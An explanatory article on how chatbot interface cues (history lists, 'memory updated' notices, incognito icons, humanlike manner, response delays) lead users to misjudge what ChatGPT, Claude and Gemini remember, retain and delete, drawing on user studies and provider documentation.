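# Interface cues that suggest memory, persistence or privacy an AI system does not have

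## What a chatbot keeps and what its interface shows

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are among the best-known general assistants, and other companies sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Each product is built around a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The company adds ordinary software around the model, including a text box, a list of past chats, a settings page and a delete button.

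Users infer what a chatbot does from its interface. A list of old chats suggests that the chatbot can consult them, the sentence "I'll remember that" suggests that it will remember, and an incognito icon suggests that nobody keeps a copy. Each of these is an interface cue, meaning anything in a product's wording, layout, icons or controls from which a user infers what the system can or will do. Many of these inferences are correct. When one is wrong, there is a cue gap, which is the difference between the property the cue leads users to believe in and the property the system has. The gaps discussed here concern memory, privacy and persistence (the ability to act, or to carry on as the same system, between a user's messages). Finding them requires some knowledge of what these systems keep, and where.

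### What the model receives

The model itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and ordinary use does not change them. Anything newer than the training has to arrive through the model's input, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and that includes what the user typed a minute ago.

The context window is the text that the software gives a language model to write a reply, and it is the only part of a conversation the model can use. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, compares it to working memory. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Anthropic's larger current models take up to a million. The user's messages share that space with the company's standing instructions to the model, any attached documents and the reply itself.

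A chatbot can still follow a conversation, because software outside the model sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their own products to Claude, shows this in its sample code. The first request contains only "Hello, Claude" and comes to 12 tokens of input. The second, which asks Claude to describe language models, comes to 30 because it also includes the greeting and Claude's reply. A programmer can insert replies that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic is testing a version in which its servers, rather than the model, hold the conversation between requests, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request.

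A long conversation can outgrow the context window. Chat applications may then drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. The full transcript stays on screen, so a user can scroll up and read a sentence that the model no longer receives. This mismatch can occur without any designer intending it. The model may also miss or misstate text that is still in the window, because accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

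### The copies around the model

Anything a chatbot appears to remember from an earlier conversation comes from storage outside the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes information in the weights, in the context window, and in external stores such as logs and user profiles, and attributes much of the confusion about chatbot "recall" to people confusing the three. For a consumer product, the external stores need to be divided further, because a user's controls affect some copies of the information but not others.

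- The visible chat history is the list of conversations in the user's account, which the user can reopen, search and delete.
- The memory feature is software around the model that stores facts or past chats and puts some of them into later context windows.
- The provider's logs are technical records of the service as it runs. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), for instance, lists interaction logs and crash data among the things the company collects.
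- Safety copies are conversations that the provider holds in order to investigate abuse or protect people, sometimes long after the user has finished with them.
- Training data is text from chats that the provider uses to improve later models, often after it has removed details that identify the user.

Retention is how long the provider keeps a copy of a conversation, regardless of what the user sees on screen. It differs between layers, so the question "does the chatbot keep my messages?" seldom has a single answer.

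### One message, sent and then deleted

A hypothetical nurse has a personal ChatGPT account and has left on both memory and the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models. The nurse types, "I found out last month that I have epilepsy. Can I keep working nights?" *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health data in 21.31% of them. A language model classified the conversations, and its health categories included diet and sleep habits as well as illness, so the share containing diagnoses must be lower.

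The software places the nurse's sentence in the context window, and the model writes an answer. If the nurse then asks "And driving?", the software sends the first message again, because otherwise the model would receive a question about driving that doesn't mention the illness. The conversation also appears in the nurse's chat history, where it stays until the nurse deletes it. Archiving the chat tidies the list but doesn't change how long the chat is kept.

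The memory feature may also save a short entry, such as "has epilepsy". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories include details that users ask the chatbot to remember and others that the system selects as useful. The answer about night shifts may contain no sign that an entry was saved. Zaman and Hoque found that more than 95% of the saved entries in their data followed a message with no request to remember anything. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", including near misspellings, so they counted entries as automatic when the request was worded differently, but this error would have to be very large to overturn the result.

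While the nurse's screen shows a chat, copies of the message may also serve purposes other than answering the nurse. In its guidance on consumer data, OpenAI says that a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors may read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

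Two weeks later the nurse deletes the chat. It disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI's support staff cannot bring it back. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

OpenAI stores saved memories apart from the chat history, so deleting a conversation does not automatically delete a memory made from it. A month later, the nurse might ask in a new chat which hospital jobs have regular hours and get an answer that takes the epilepsy into account, even though the only conversation that mentioned it is gone from the list. To remove the fact, the nurse has to delete both the chat and the memory, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days after that.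 If the nurse had also uploaded a neurologist's letter and ChatGPT had saved it as a separate file, the nurse would have to delete that file too.

Deletion is least effective once a chat has been used for training. Deleting the chat can keep it out of future training, but no delete button removes its text from a finished model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that, for Claude, data stays in models the company has already trained and in training runs already under way.

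Retention rules vary by provider. Anthropic removes a deleted Claude chat from its back-end storage within 30 days, but if its automated systems have flagged the chat as breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original activity. The nurse could also have used a temporary chat, sometimes called incognito, which stays out of the visible history. In ChatGPT, this would have prevented the conversation from creating new memories, though OpenAI may still keep a copy for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

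### What users believe, and how much a cue has to do with it

Few people know any of this in detail. They use chatbots with a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, which may be right or wrong. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT, which at the time passed the request to the travel company Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search. The participants then drew where their data went. Their pictures of the ChatGPT arrangement were simpler and more alike, and they trusted it more, even though it involved a second company. The sample was small and both booking tools were experimental, but the participants' trust seems to have depended more on the simplicity of their pictures than on where their data actually went.

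*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust in machines from long before chatbots. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, while overtrust exceeds it and distrust falls short. As an example of overtrust, the paper describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, it describes operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

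Lee and See add that people can trust a machine as a whole or only one of its functions. The nurse, for example, would be right to expect ChatGPT to bring up epilepsy next month but wrong to expect the delete button to prevent it. A survey that asked only "how much do you trust ChatGPT?" would not capture either expectation.

A wrong belief is not yet evidence against a cue, since users may have arrived with it. The effect of a cue is therefore a difference between two shares:

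effect = share of users who hold the belief when the cue is shown − share who hold it when the cue is not shown

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers randomly assign 600 volunteers to three versions of a chat window, 200 to each, and ask whether the provider erases the conversation as soon as the user closes the window. In the plain version, 46 people (23%) say yes. In a version with an incognito icon, 124 people (62%) say yes, so the icon raises the share by 39 percentage points. Without the plain version for comparison, researchers could wrongly attribute the full 62% to the icon. In the third version, the icon comes with the line "We keep a copy for 30 days", and 30 people (15%) say yes. Together, the icon and the line lower the share by 8 points compared with the plain window.

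Random assignment matters because people who choose a private mode probably already believe in it. The 39-point figure does not show whether the icon misleads anyone, because that depends on what the provider stores, which the experiment cannot establish. If the provider did erase each conversation on closing, users would be right to believe the icon and there would be no cue gap. A change in belief also may not change what people do. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. A user may therefore doubt the icon and still type in a diagnosis because it is late and the question is urgent.

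Some users think a chatbot remembers more than it does, and others think it remembers less. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier sessions as if the model could still read them. One asked it to repeat instructions they had given "earlier", and the chatbot replied that it retained nothing between interactions. Another insisted, "no, i gave you the script already". The researchers excluded anyone who had pasted the old material back in, reasoning that these users did not expect the model to have it.

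Others assume that the system forgets when it does not. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory feature. Several believed that memory lasts only as long as one chat window, and some opened a new chat to clear it. That roughly describes the context window, but a memory feature can carry information from one chat to another. Other participants feared that their conversations went straight into the model's training, confusing the memory feature with a separate use of the same text. One participant did not know how memory worked, and another was unsure whether the feature existed.

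Lin finds the same confusion in official guidance. The American Psychological Association warns that the organisation running an AI tool will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin objects that this warning lumps together products that store and reuse data in very different ways. His objection has some merit for business accounts, whose content OpenAI does not use for training by default. But the warning seems about right for the personal accounts that most people have, and OpenAI and Google give their own users much the same advice.

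One person can also make both errors about the same fact. In a very long chat, the nurse might ask about a new prescription without mentioning the epilepsy, because the message about it is still on the screen. If the software has already dropped that message from the context window, the nurse may get advice that doesn't account for the illness. The nurse might later delete the chat and assume the diagnosis is gone, but the saved memory remains, and the diagnosis may turn up in an answer months later, perhaps while a colleague is looking at the screen.

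## How a chatbot's manner changes trust and disclosure

Wrong beliefs about a chatbot do the most harm when they change what people tell it. Self-disclosure here means telling a chatbot personal facts or feelings. A cue can increase it by changing a belief, which then changes behaviour, though either step can fail. For example, the nurse sees an incognito icon, concludes that nobody will keep the conversation, and mentions the epilepsy.

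If a cue works through a single belief, its effect on disclosure is the product of the two steps:

effect on disclosure = effect on the belief × difference the belief makes to disclosure

In the invented experiment described earlier, the icon raised by 39 percentage points the share of people who expected the provider to erase the chat. If this expectation raises a person's chance of typing in a diagnosis from 30% to 40%, the icon would raise disclosure by 39 × 0.10, or about 4 percentage points. A cue can change many people's beliefs but affect their behaviour so little that only a large study would detect the difference.

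Unlike an incognito icon, a chatbot's manner has nothing to do with storage, so users can't learn from it who keeps their messages. But when software writes "I", has a first name or pauses before answering, users may treat it more like a person and expect the same discretion from it as from a person who talked that way.

### Social rules applied to machines

The idea that people respond socially to machines is much older than today's chatbots. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported experiments in which even people who knew computers well judged them by rules meant for people, such as the rule that praise of others is more believable than praise of oneself. As Schechtman describes the method, the researchers took a well-established finding from social psychology, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again.

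Politeness is the best-known case. People tend to soften their criticism when the person they are judging is the one asking. In *Are people polite to computers?*, 30 participants did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings. A second study, also with 30 people, found the same with computers that used a voice. Both studies were small, with about ten people for each way of answering. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, tested 48 people and found that a few cues were enough to give a computer a "personality", and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human one.

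People can respond this way without believing that a computer has feelings. According to Schechtman, the proposed explanation was that people respond "mindlessly" to social cues from people and machines alike. That complicates the two-step account. If people confide in a chatbot out of social habit, the cue affects their behaviour without changing any belief they could report, and correcting their beliefs may have little effect.

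### First-person speech, names, pauses and voices

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of humanlike design. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday matters such as food. On a rating scale, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. When asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of its replies. Few participants probably thought of the chatbot as conscious before they were asked.

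The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to four versions of the chatbot. One set of changes gave it a first name, a human emoji, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. Another made it warm and had it ask friendly follow-up questions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Together, the two sets raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot seemed by 0.39 on a five-point scale, and either set alone raised them by about half that. Participants also wrote more to the most humanlike version.

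People did not trust the more humanlike chatbots more on average. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a game in which a player decides how many points to give a partner who may or may not return the favour. People gave almost exactly the same number of points to the most and least humanlike chatbots, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small differences. Results differed in some countries. In Brazil, people who met the humanlike versions said they trusted AI more, while in Japan a version with a humanlike design but no added warmth lowered stated trust. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers treat these differences as exploratory.

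This is strong evidence against the common assumption that a humanlike manner creates trust everywhere. It is weaker evidence about privacy, because a trust game measures whether people expect fair treatment over points. The researchers also deliberately kept the conversations away from sensitive topics and did not test what participants thought would happen to their words. They changed the name along with several other features, so the effect of a name alone remains unknown.

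The topic of conversation may matter a good deal. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their result may not hold when people want medical advice, financial guidance or emotional support in a crisis. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) predicted that subjective topics would make a chatbot seem more human, while objective topics would affect trust. Studying chats about recipes may reveal little about misplaced trust.

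*Humanizing Machines* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that first-person speech ("I") and emotional language make a chatbot's answers seem more credible and less risky. When the chatbot fails, the same wording makes users angrier because they expected more. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes an unplanned cue in a menstrual-health chatbot that conversed in Urdu written in Latin letters. Urdu verbs show the speaker's gender, and the model began to use feminine forms such as "karungi" ("I will do") without any instruction to present itself as a woman. Its apparent femininity made users more willing to ask sensitive questions and helped them see it as a safe place. The study had no masculine or neutral version for comparison, so the verbs may explain only part of this effect.

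Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 US adults complete writing or advice tasks with a chatbot whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The software produced the longer waits by holding back text that the model had already started writing, so the extra time did not improve the answers. Participants still rated the replies as more thoughtful after the longer waits (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7, against 5.76 after two seconds). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. That belief was false for most of the wait, which makes the pause a clear example of a cue gap. But neither trust ratings nor the number of messages people sent differed significantly between the groups. The researchers excluded 63 people whose replies arrived later than planned, which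 weakens the random assignment a little.

A typing indicator, such as three moving dots, can fill the same pause. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reviews studies in which people preferred a short delay to a long one or none at all because it seemed more realistic, and in which an indicator gave newcomers a stronger feeling that somebody was there. *Beyond Words* (2025) notes that the effect depends on a person's earlier experience with chatbots. A written message may matter more than dots. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust, although delays without a message did not increase trust in their own study.

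There is less evidence on voice. The politeness study found the same response to a voice as to text, which gives no reason to think that a voice strengthens the effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested only text but suspect that speech might produce stronger reactions.

Trust also does not reliably predict disclosure. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, review several cases in which a more humanlike manner made people less forthcoming. In one, participants felt a stronger social presence in the more humanlike of two imaginary financial chatbots, but were more willing to give their information to the factual one. In another, people disclosed less when answering health questions after small talk with a chatbot whose replies were more relevant to what they had said. Perhaps a chatbot that seems more human also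 seems more able to judge people.

### Chatbots that refer to earlier conversations

A chatbot that refers to last week's conversation reveals that the conversation was stored. Cox and colleagues tested how such references affect people's opinion of the chatbot and their privacy concerns. They had 169 people, mostly in their early twenties, talk to a chatbot about dental flossing once a week for three weeks. One version quoted people's answers from the previous week word for word, another paraphrased them, and the third referred to the earlier discussion only in general terms.

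Participants found the quoting and paraphrasing versions more engaging and intelligent. The quoting version also made people more concerned that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information. That was the only clear difference among six privacy questions, and it could be due to chance given the number of comparisons, although most of the others leaned the same way. Average concern was below the midpoint of the scale in every group, and the length of people's answers did not differ. Flossing is also only a mildly sensitive topic. In interviews afterwards, some people called it embarrassing and others thought it hardly worth keeping private.

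The researchers stored the answers in all three versions, and every participant had read this before starting. The versions differed in how visible they made the storage. One interviewee, on seeing an earlier answer come back, thought, "they record everything". For that person, the rephrased answer closed a cue gap that the vaguer version would have left open. Privacy concern can therefore be a sign that a cue is working, and a chatbot that never mentions the past may seem more private than it is. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) examines the opposite case, a chatbot presented as a friendly stranger.

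Memory seems to have a larger effect when a chatbot calls people to check on their health. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) examines CareCall, which phones people living alone in South Korea once a week and chats for two or three minutes. Local officials monitor the recordings and contact anyone who seems unwell. The first version stored nothing between calls. A later version summarised each call under five topics, including health, meals and sleep, and fed the summaries to the model in later calls, so it could ask, "How is your leg feeling?"

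The researchers compared 66 people who had the version with memory and 81 who had the version without it, over their first ten weeks. They counted 342 detailed statements about health in 576 calls with memory (0.59 per call) and 182 in 676 calls without it (0.27 per call). People with the memory version also expressed more appreciation and stayed on the line longer, for an average of 88 seconds compared with 75. But they said less about physical activity, probably because the chatbot steered them towards health and ended each call after at most 15 exchanges.

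Several things other than memory could have widened the gap between the groups. The groups came from different municipalities and different months of 2022, and the later group's calls ran past the release of ChatGPT. The researchers also dropped 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never used its memory with them, but they applied no matching filter to the group without memory. A person generally had to mention an illness or a pet before the chatbot could ask about it again, so the filter favoured people who were already talkative. The true effect of memory is therefore probably smaller than the raw difference, though in the logs people did move from "I have pain all over" to particular conditions and treatments after specific questions.

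Specific questions may also explain much of the effect without any change in trust. Someone who hears "Do you have discomfort anywhere?" every week will give the same brief answer each time, while a question about last week's insomnia invites more. Some users read more into the questions. One of the nine people Jo and colleagues interviewed, aged 81, said the chatbot felt more caring than human beings. A 65-year-old man was impressed when it asked about his visit to a clinic, and felt as if it were not a machine. But he disliked its questions about his medication and usually avoided them by saying he was doing all right. The chatbot did remember, so a cue gap would arise only if users inferred something more, such as affection or secrecy.

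A ten-week study is long for this field. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI support for mental health, notes that people begin to confide in chatbots after spending time with them, and that long-term research remains scarce.

### Disclosure without trust

Misleading cues might affect disclosure less than they seem to. People may tell chatbots private things because they have given up on privacy, or because they value a quick answer more than secrecy. If so, correcting the cues would not change what people type.

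For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Asked on a 100-point scale whether their chats with chatbots would stay private, participants averaged 40, which leans towards doubt, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 27% mental health.

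The participants who doubted that their chats were private may not be the ones who disclosed sensitive information. The answers about privacy had a standard deviation of 28 points, so a sizeable minority must have expected their chats to stay private, and those people may account for much of the sensitive use. Other answers suggest that the participants still cared somewhat about privacy. On average, they were unwilling to give up their email, search history or access to their devices in exchange for a hypothetical chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. They were fairly willing to share their chatbot history, perhaps because they assumed the company already had it.

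DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, from June 2026, found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. Only 14% of all respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. If AI users trust these companies at the same rate, then at least 18% of AI users, more than half of those who had confided in a chatbot, lack that trust. AI users probably trust the companies somewhat more than non-users do, which would lower this minimum. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy and offers its own private AI chat service, so it benefits from alarming results.

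The same survey also supports the false-belief account. More than half of respondents (53%) did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots use conversations for training by default, and only 25% knew that the authorities could subpoena those conversations. A person can distrust AI companies in general and still be wrong about what a particular button does, so the same user can be resigned and also hold false beliefs. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust in a machine and trust in one of its functions.

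Interviews also point to false beliefs among users. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), people who used general chatbots for mental health said they felt comfortable telling them the sort of thing they would tell a therapist, often without considering the risks or removing identifying details. The paper links this to the chatbots' humanlike style, though it did not compare them with a less humanlike chatbot. Some users also wrongly believe that health-privacy law covers chatbots.

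People still hold some things back. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen's *From Awareness to Practice* surveyed 267 US chatbot users recruited through social media and personal contacts. Few read privacy policies closely, and most were reluctant to share social security or credit card numbers, though they were more willing to reveal preferences. A simpler explanation than resignation is that people recognise the danger of sharing a card number but don't see the same danger in asking about night shifts and epilepsy. If they had given up on privacy entirely, they would have no reason to withhold card numbers.

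Users may also not be thinking about privacy at all. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students think aloud while doing tasks in a copy of ChatGPT. The students did not know the study was about privacy and mostly concentrated on the tasks. In a later session, a panel in the interface flagged personal details before they sent each message and offered to disguise them. The students then began to protect information, sometimes beyond what the panel had flagged. Every student used the panel second, so the order may have affected the results. The personal details also came from the researchers' task materials, so the students may have been less careful with them than with their own. Still, their behaviour fits inattention better than resignation to losing privacy.

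Separating these explanations would take an experiment that records both what each person believes and what that person types. Researchers could let people ask their own health questions and randomly assign them to four chat windows. One would be plain. Another would ask "Send this message?" before each message, without mentioning privacy. A third would state accurately how long the provider keeps a copy. The last would add a button to that statement that really does delete the copy. The explanations predict different results, compared with the plain window:

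| Why people disclose | Neutral question | Accurate statement | Statement and working delete button |
|---|---|---|---|
| They wrongly think the chat is private | Little change | They disclose less | They disclose less, or use the button |
| They think privacy is already lost | Little change | Little change | Many use the button |
| The answer matters more to them | Little change | Little change | Few use the button |
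| They are not thinking about privacy | They disclose less | They disclose less | They disclose less, or use the button |

A resigned user might not trust the button either, so the researchers would have to ask about that too. The experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 4 percentage points, like the one in the invented example. At the $4 that Tan and colleagues paid each participant, payments would total about $37,000.

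## Signs that a chatbot remembers

People seldom see a memory feature at work. They see signs of it, and they judge from these what the chatbot knows about them.

The most familiar sign is the history sidebar, which lets users reopen old chats. Whether the model also receives any of that text depends on the product and sometimes on the subscription. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can search past chats only for people on paid plans. Free users therefore see a list of conversations that Claude cannot search, though a separate memory feature may hold notes from them.

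ChatGPT has also shown a short "memory updated" notice when it saves a fact. If no notice appears, users may assume that nothing was saved. When Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves, the notice did not appear every time, though they don't say how often it was missing. A list of saved memories on the settings page can mislead in a similar way, because it looks complete even when the model can receive other stored information.

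The words "I'll remember that" are the least reliable sign, because a model can write them whether or not the software stores anything. Advertising can also suggest memory. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes Google's assurance that Gemini "understands you".

Unprompted recall, in which a chatbot uses something from an earlier chat that the user has not mentioned in the current one, is better evidence. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reports that Willison asked ChatGPT to put a pelican costume on the dog in a photograph. ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where Willison lives. When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting and that Willison had mentioned being there before. This shows that some old information reached the model, but not how much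 else came with it. Willison also had to repeat a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because the model could have got the town from earlier chats.

### From a message to a later chat

A memory feature has to pick out facts, store them, select some for a new chat and insert those into the context window. Products do each step differently.

In the design that OpenAI launched in April 2024, ChatGPT picks out facts during the conversation and saves them by calling a tool named "bio". Calling a tool means writing an instruction for other software to carry out. When the nurse mentions epilepsy, the model may send this tool a sentence such as "User has epilepsy". The software stores the sentence and returns a fixed confirmation. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used that confirmation to find memories in data that people had exported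 from their accounts.

OpenAI later added a background process that, according to its *Dreaming*, draws on many chats at once and keeps rewriting what the software has stored. The company introduced a first version in April 2025 and a much stronger one in June 2026, partly because saved notes go out of date. A note that someone is going to Singapore in July is wrong by August, but the process can change it to say that the person went. Anthropic made the opposite change. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended and now saves facts as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

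Chatbots also store memories differently. ChatGPT's older design keeps a list of single sentences, and its newer one maintains a broader summary. Claude keeps short files, one for each topic. By default it stores nothing about health, religion, politics and similar subjects, so it should not save the nurse's epilepsy unless the nurse turns on a setting for sensitive topics. Claude then displays a notice whenever it saves something sensitive.

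The software must then select what to use. One method is to insert the same summary into every new chat. Willison first assumed that ChatGPT searched old conversations, but an investigation by Johann Rehberger persuaded him that, in 2025, it was inserting a summary. Another method is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches stored text for passages that fit the request and adds only those to the context window. Claude searches past chats this way. OpenAI now states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a reply, and does not search the history every time.

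The selected text enters the context window with the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary by asking for the sections by name. The summary covered his home town, his cooking and his liking for pelicans. It also listed his account's age as 237 weeks and rated 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality". A model can invent details when asked about its input, but much of the summary matched his life closely enough that most of it was probably real.

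A fact affects a later answer only if it survives every step:

share of answers that use the fact = share saved × share still stored correctly × share selected × share used

Each share here covers only the cases that passed the previous step. If each were 90%, an invented figure, the fact would reach about 66% of the answers that needed it. Real systems now do better than that. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI's own scores rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 for recalling facts, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate as time passes. A user who takes "I'll remember that" literally still expects more than the system delivers.

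### Memories that users can read and memories they cannot

Willison complained mainly about control. He could read ChatGPT's saved memories one by one and delete any he disliked. The newer feature, which recalls past chats, gave him no such list, and he saw its contents only because he knew how to ask for them.

That difference has since narrowed. ChatGPT now has a memory summary that users can read and correct, and a Sources panel may appear under a reply to show which past chats, saved memories, files or emails contributed to it. OpenAI states that the summary may omit details and that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. Even if the nurse finds no mention of epilepsy in the summary, ChatGPT may still use that information.

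Anthropic states in Claude's documentation that users can see everything Claude remembers, organized by topic, and can edit or delete each file. Searches of past chats appear on screen as a separate step, with links to the original conversations. But saved memory and chat search are separate functions, and a control for one may not affect the other. For example, a user on a paid plan who has left the sensitive topics setting off could find no file on epilepsy, but Claude could still retrieve an old chat about seizures if asked what they had discussed.

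Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes Gemini's memory setting as on by default. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that users can ask in the chat whether Gemini drew on past conversations. The model generates that reply, so users should give it less weight than a link to the old chat.

Several controls do less than their names suggest:

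| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The chat, file or email that contains it |
| ChatGPT: "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and stops the feature | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns the feature back on |
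| Claude: deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | Memory entries that Claude made from it |
| Claude: turning memory off for one chat | Stops Claude using or saving memories there | The chat itself, which a search from another chat can still find |

Claude marks a chat that has memory turned off with a crossed-out memory icon. Users could easily take this to mean that no other chat will draw on the conversation, but other chats still can if the user has chat search on.

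Advice about these products also goes out of date quickly. In 2025 Willison concluded that archiving a conversation would keep it from influencing later ones. OpenAI now says that to make ChatGPT forget something, users must remove it from their archived chats, among other places.

### How users picture memory

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through online questionnaires and sorted their answers into four mental models of memory. Some participants believed that memory ends with the chat, and others that it works by training the model. A third belief, often held by people with technical experience, was that the system processes what users type and keeps the useful parts. The remaining participants said they did not know how memory works, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

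The belief that the system keeps the useful parts of a conversation is closest to the truth. A software engineering student guessed that it analyses a conversation, extracts the points worth keeping and puts them in a separate "memory", which is a fair description of ChatGPT's bio tool. The belief that memory ends with the conversation is harder to call wrong, because it would be correct for a product without a memory feature, and participants also used other chatbots and older versions of ChatGPT.

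The interviews also show how easily people blame the wrong kind of memory for a fault. One participant complained that the model kept changing code to fit their first requirement long after it had ceased to apply, and got around this by starting a new chat. Zhang and colleagues count this as inaccurate memory, but the old requirement was more likely still in the context window, in which case a new chat was the right fix. Another participant's questions about combustion later appeared in unrelated course material, which sounds more like a fault in a memory feature.

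Even people who used the feature had little idea what it was doing. One had switched it on but never opened the page for managing it, and objected that the system shows what it has added to memory but not which memory it has used. ChatGPT's Sources panel now partly fills that gap. Another could delete a memory in the app but doubted that the company also deleted it from its database. The study is too small to show how common these views are.

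Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from more varied backgrounds. The participants thought that ChatGPT's memory, unlike a person's, was detailed, accurate and unemotional and did not forget, but that both kinds of memory help to build a relationship. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them, and they wanted memories that were easier to see and control.

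The surprise is good evidence that they had learned little from the interface, but without a comparison group it does not show which cue, if any, misled them. The belief that the memory is accurate may matter more. It is inconsistent with OpenAI's own scores, and people who hold it have little reason to open the list and look for mistakes.

### What the stored memories contain

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the study. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

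The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 memories (4%) followed such a request, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked, although this word search, like Zaman and Hoque's, can miss requests. Zaman and Hoque found a similar result among users outside Europe and the United States, so the pattern isn't limited to rich countries. Yet OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* described saved memories in mid-2026 as details that users had "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, which created a cue gap for its readers.

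GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing the kinds that European law protects most strongly, such as health or religion. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants. At the time, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless asked. The model's labels matched the researchers' labels only 74% of the time, so these percentages are rough.

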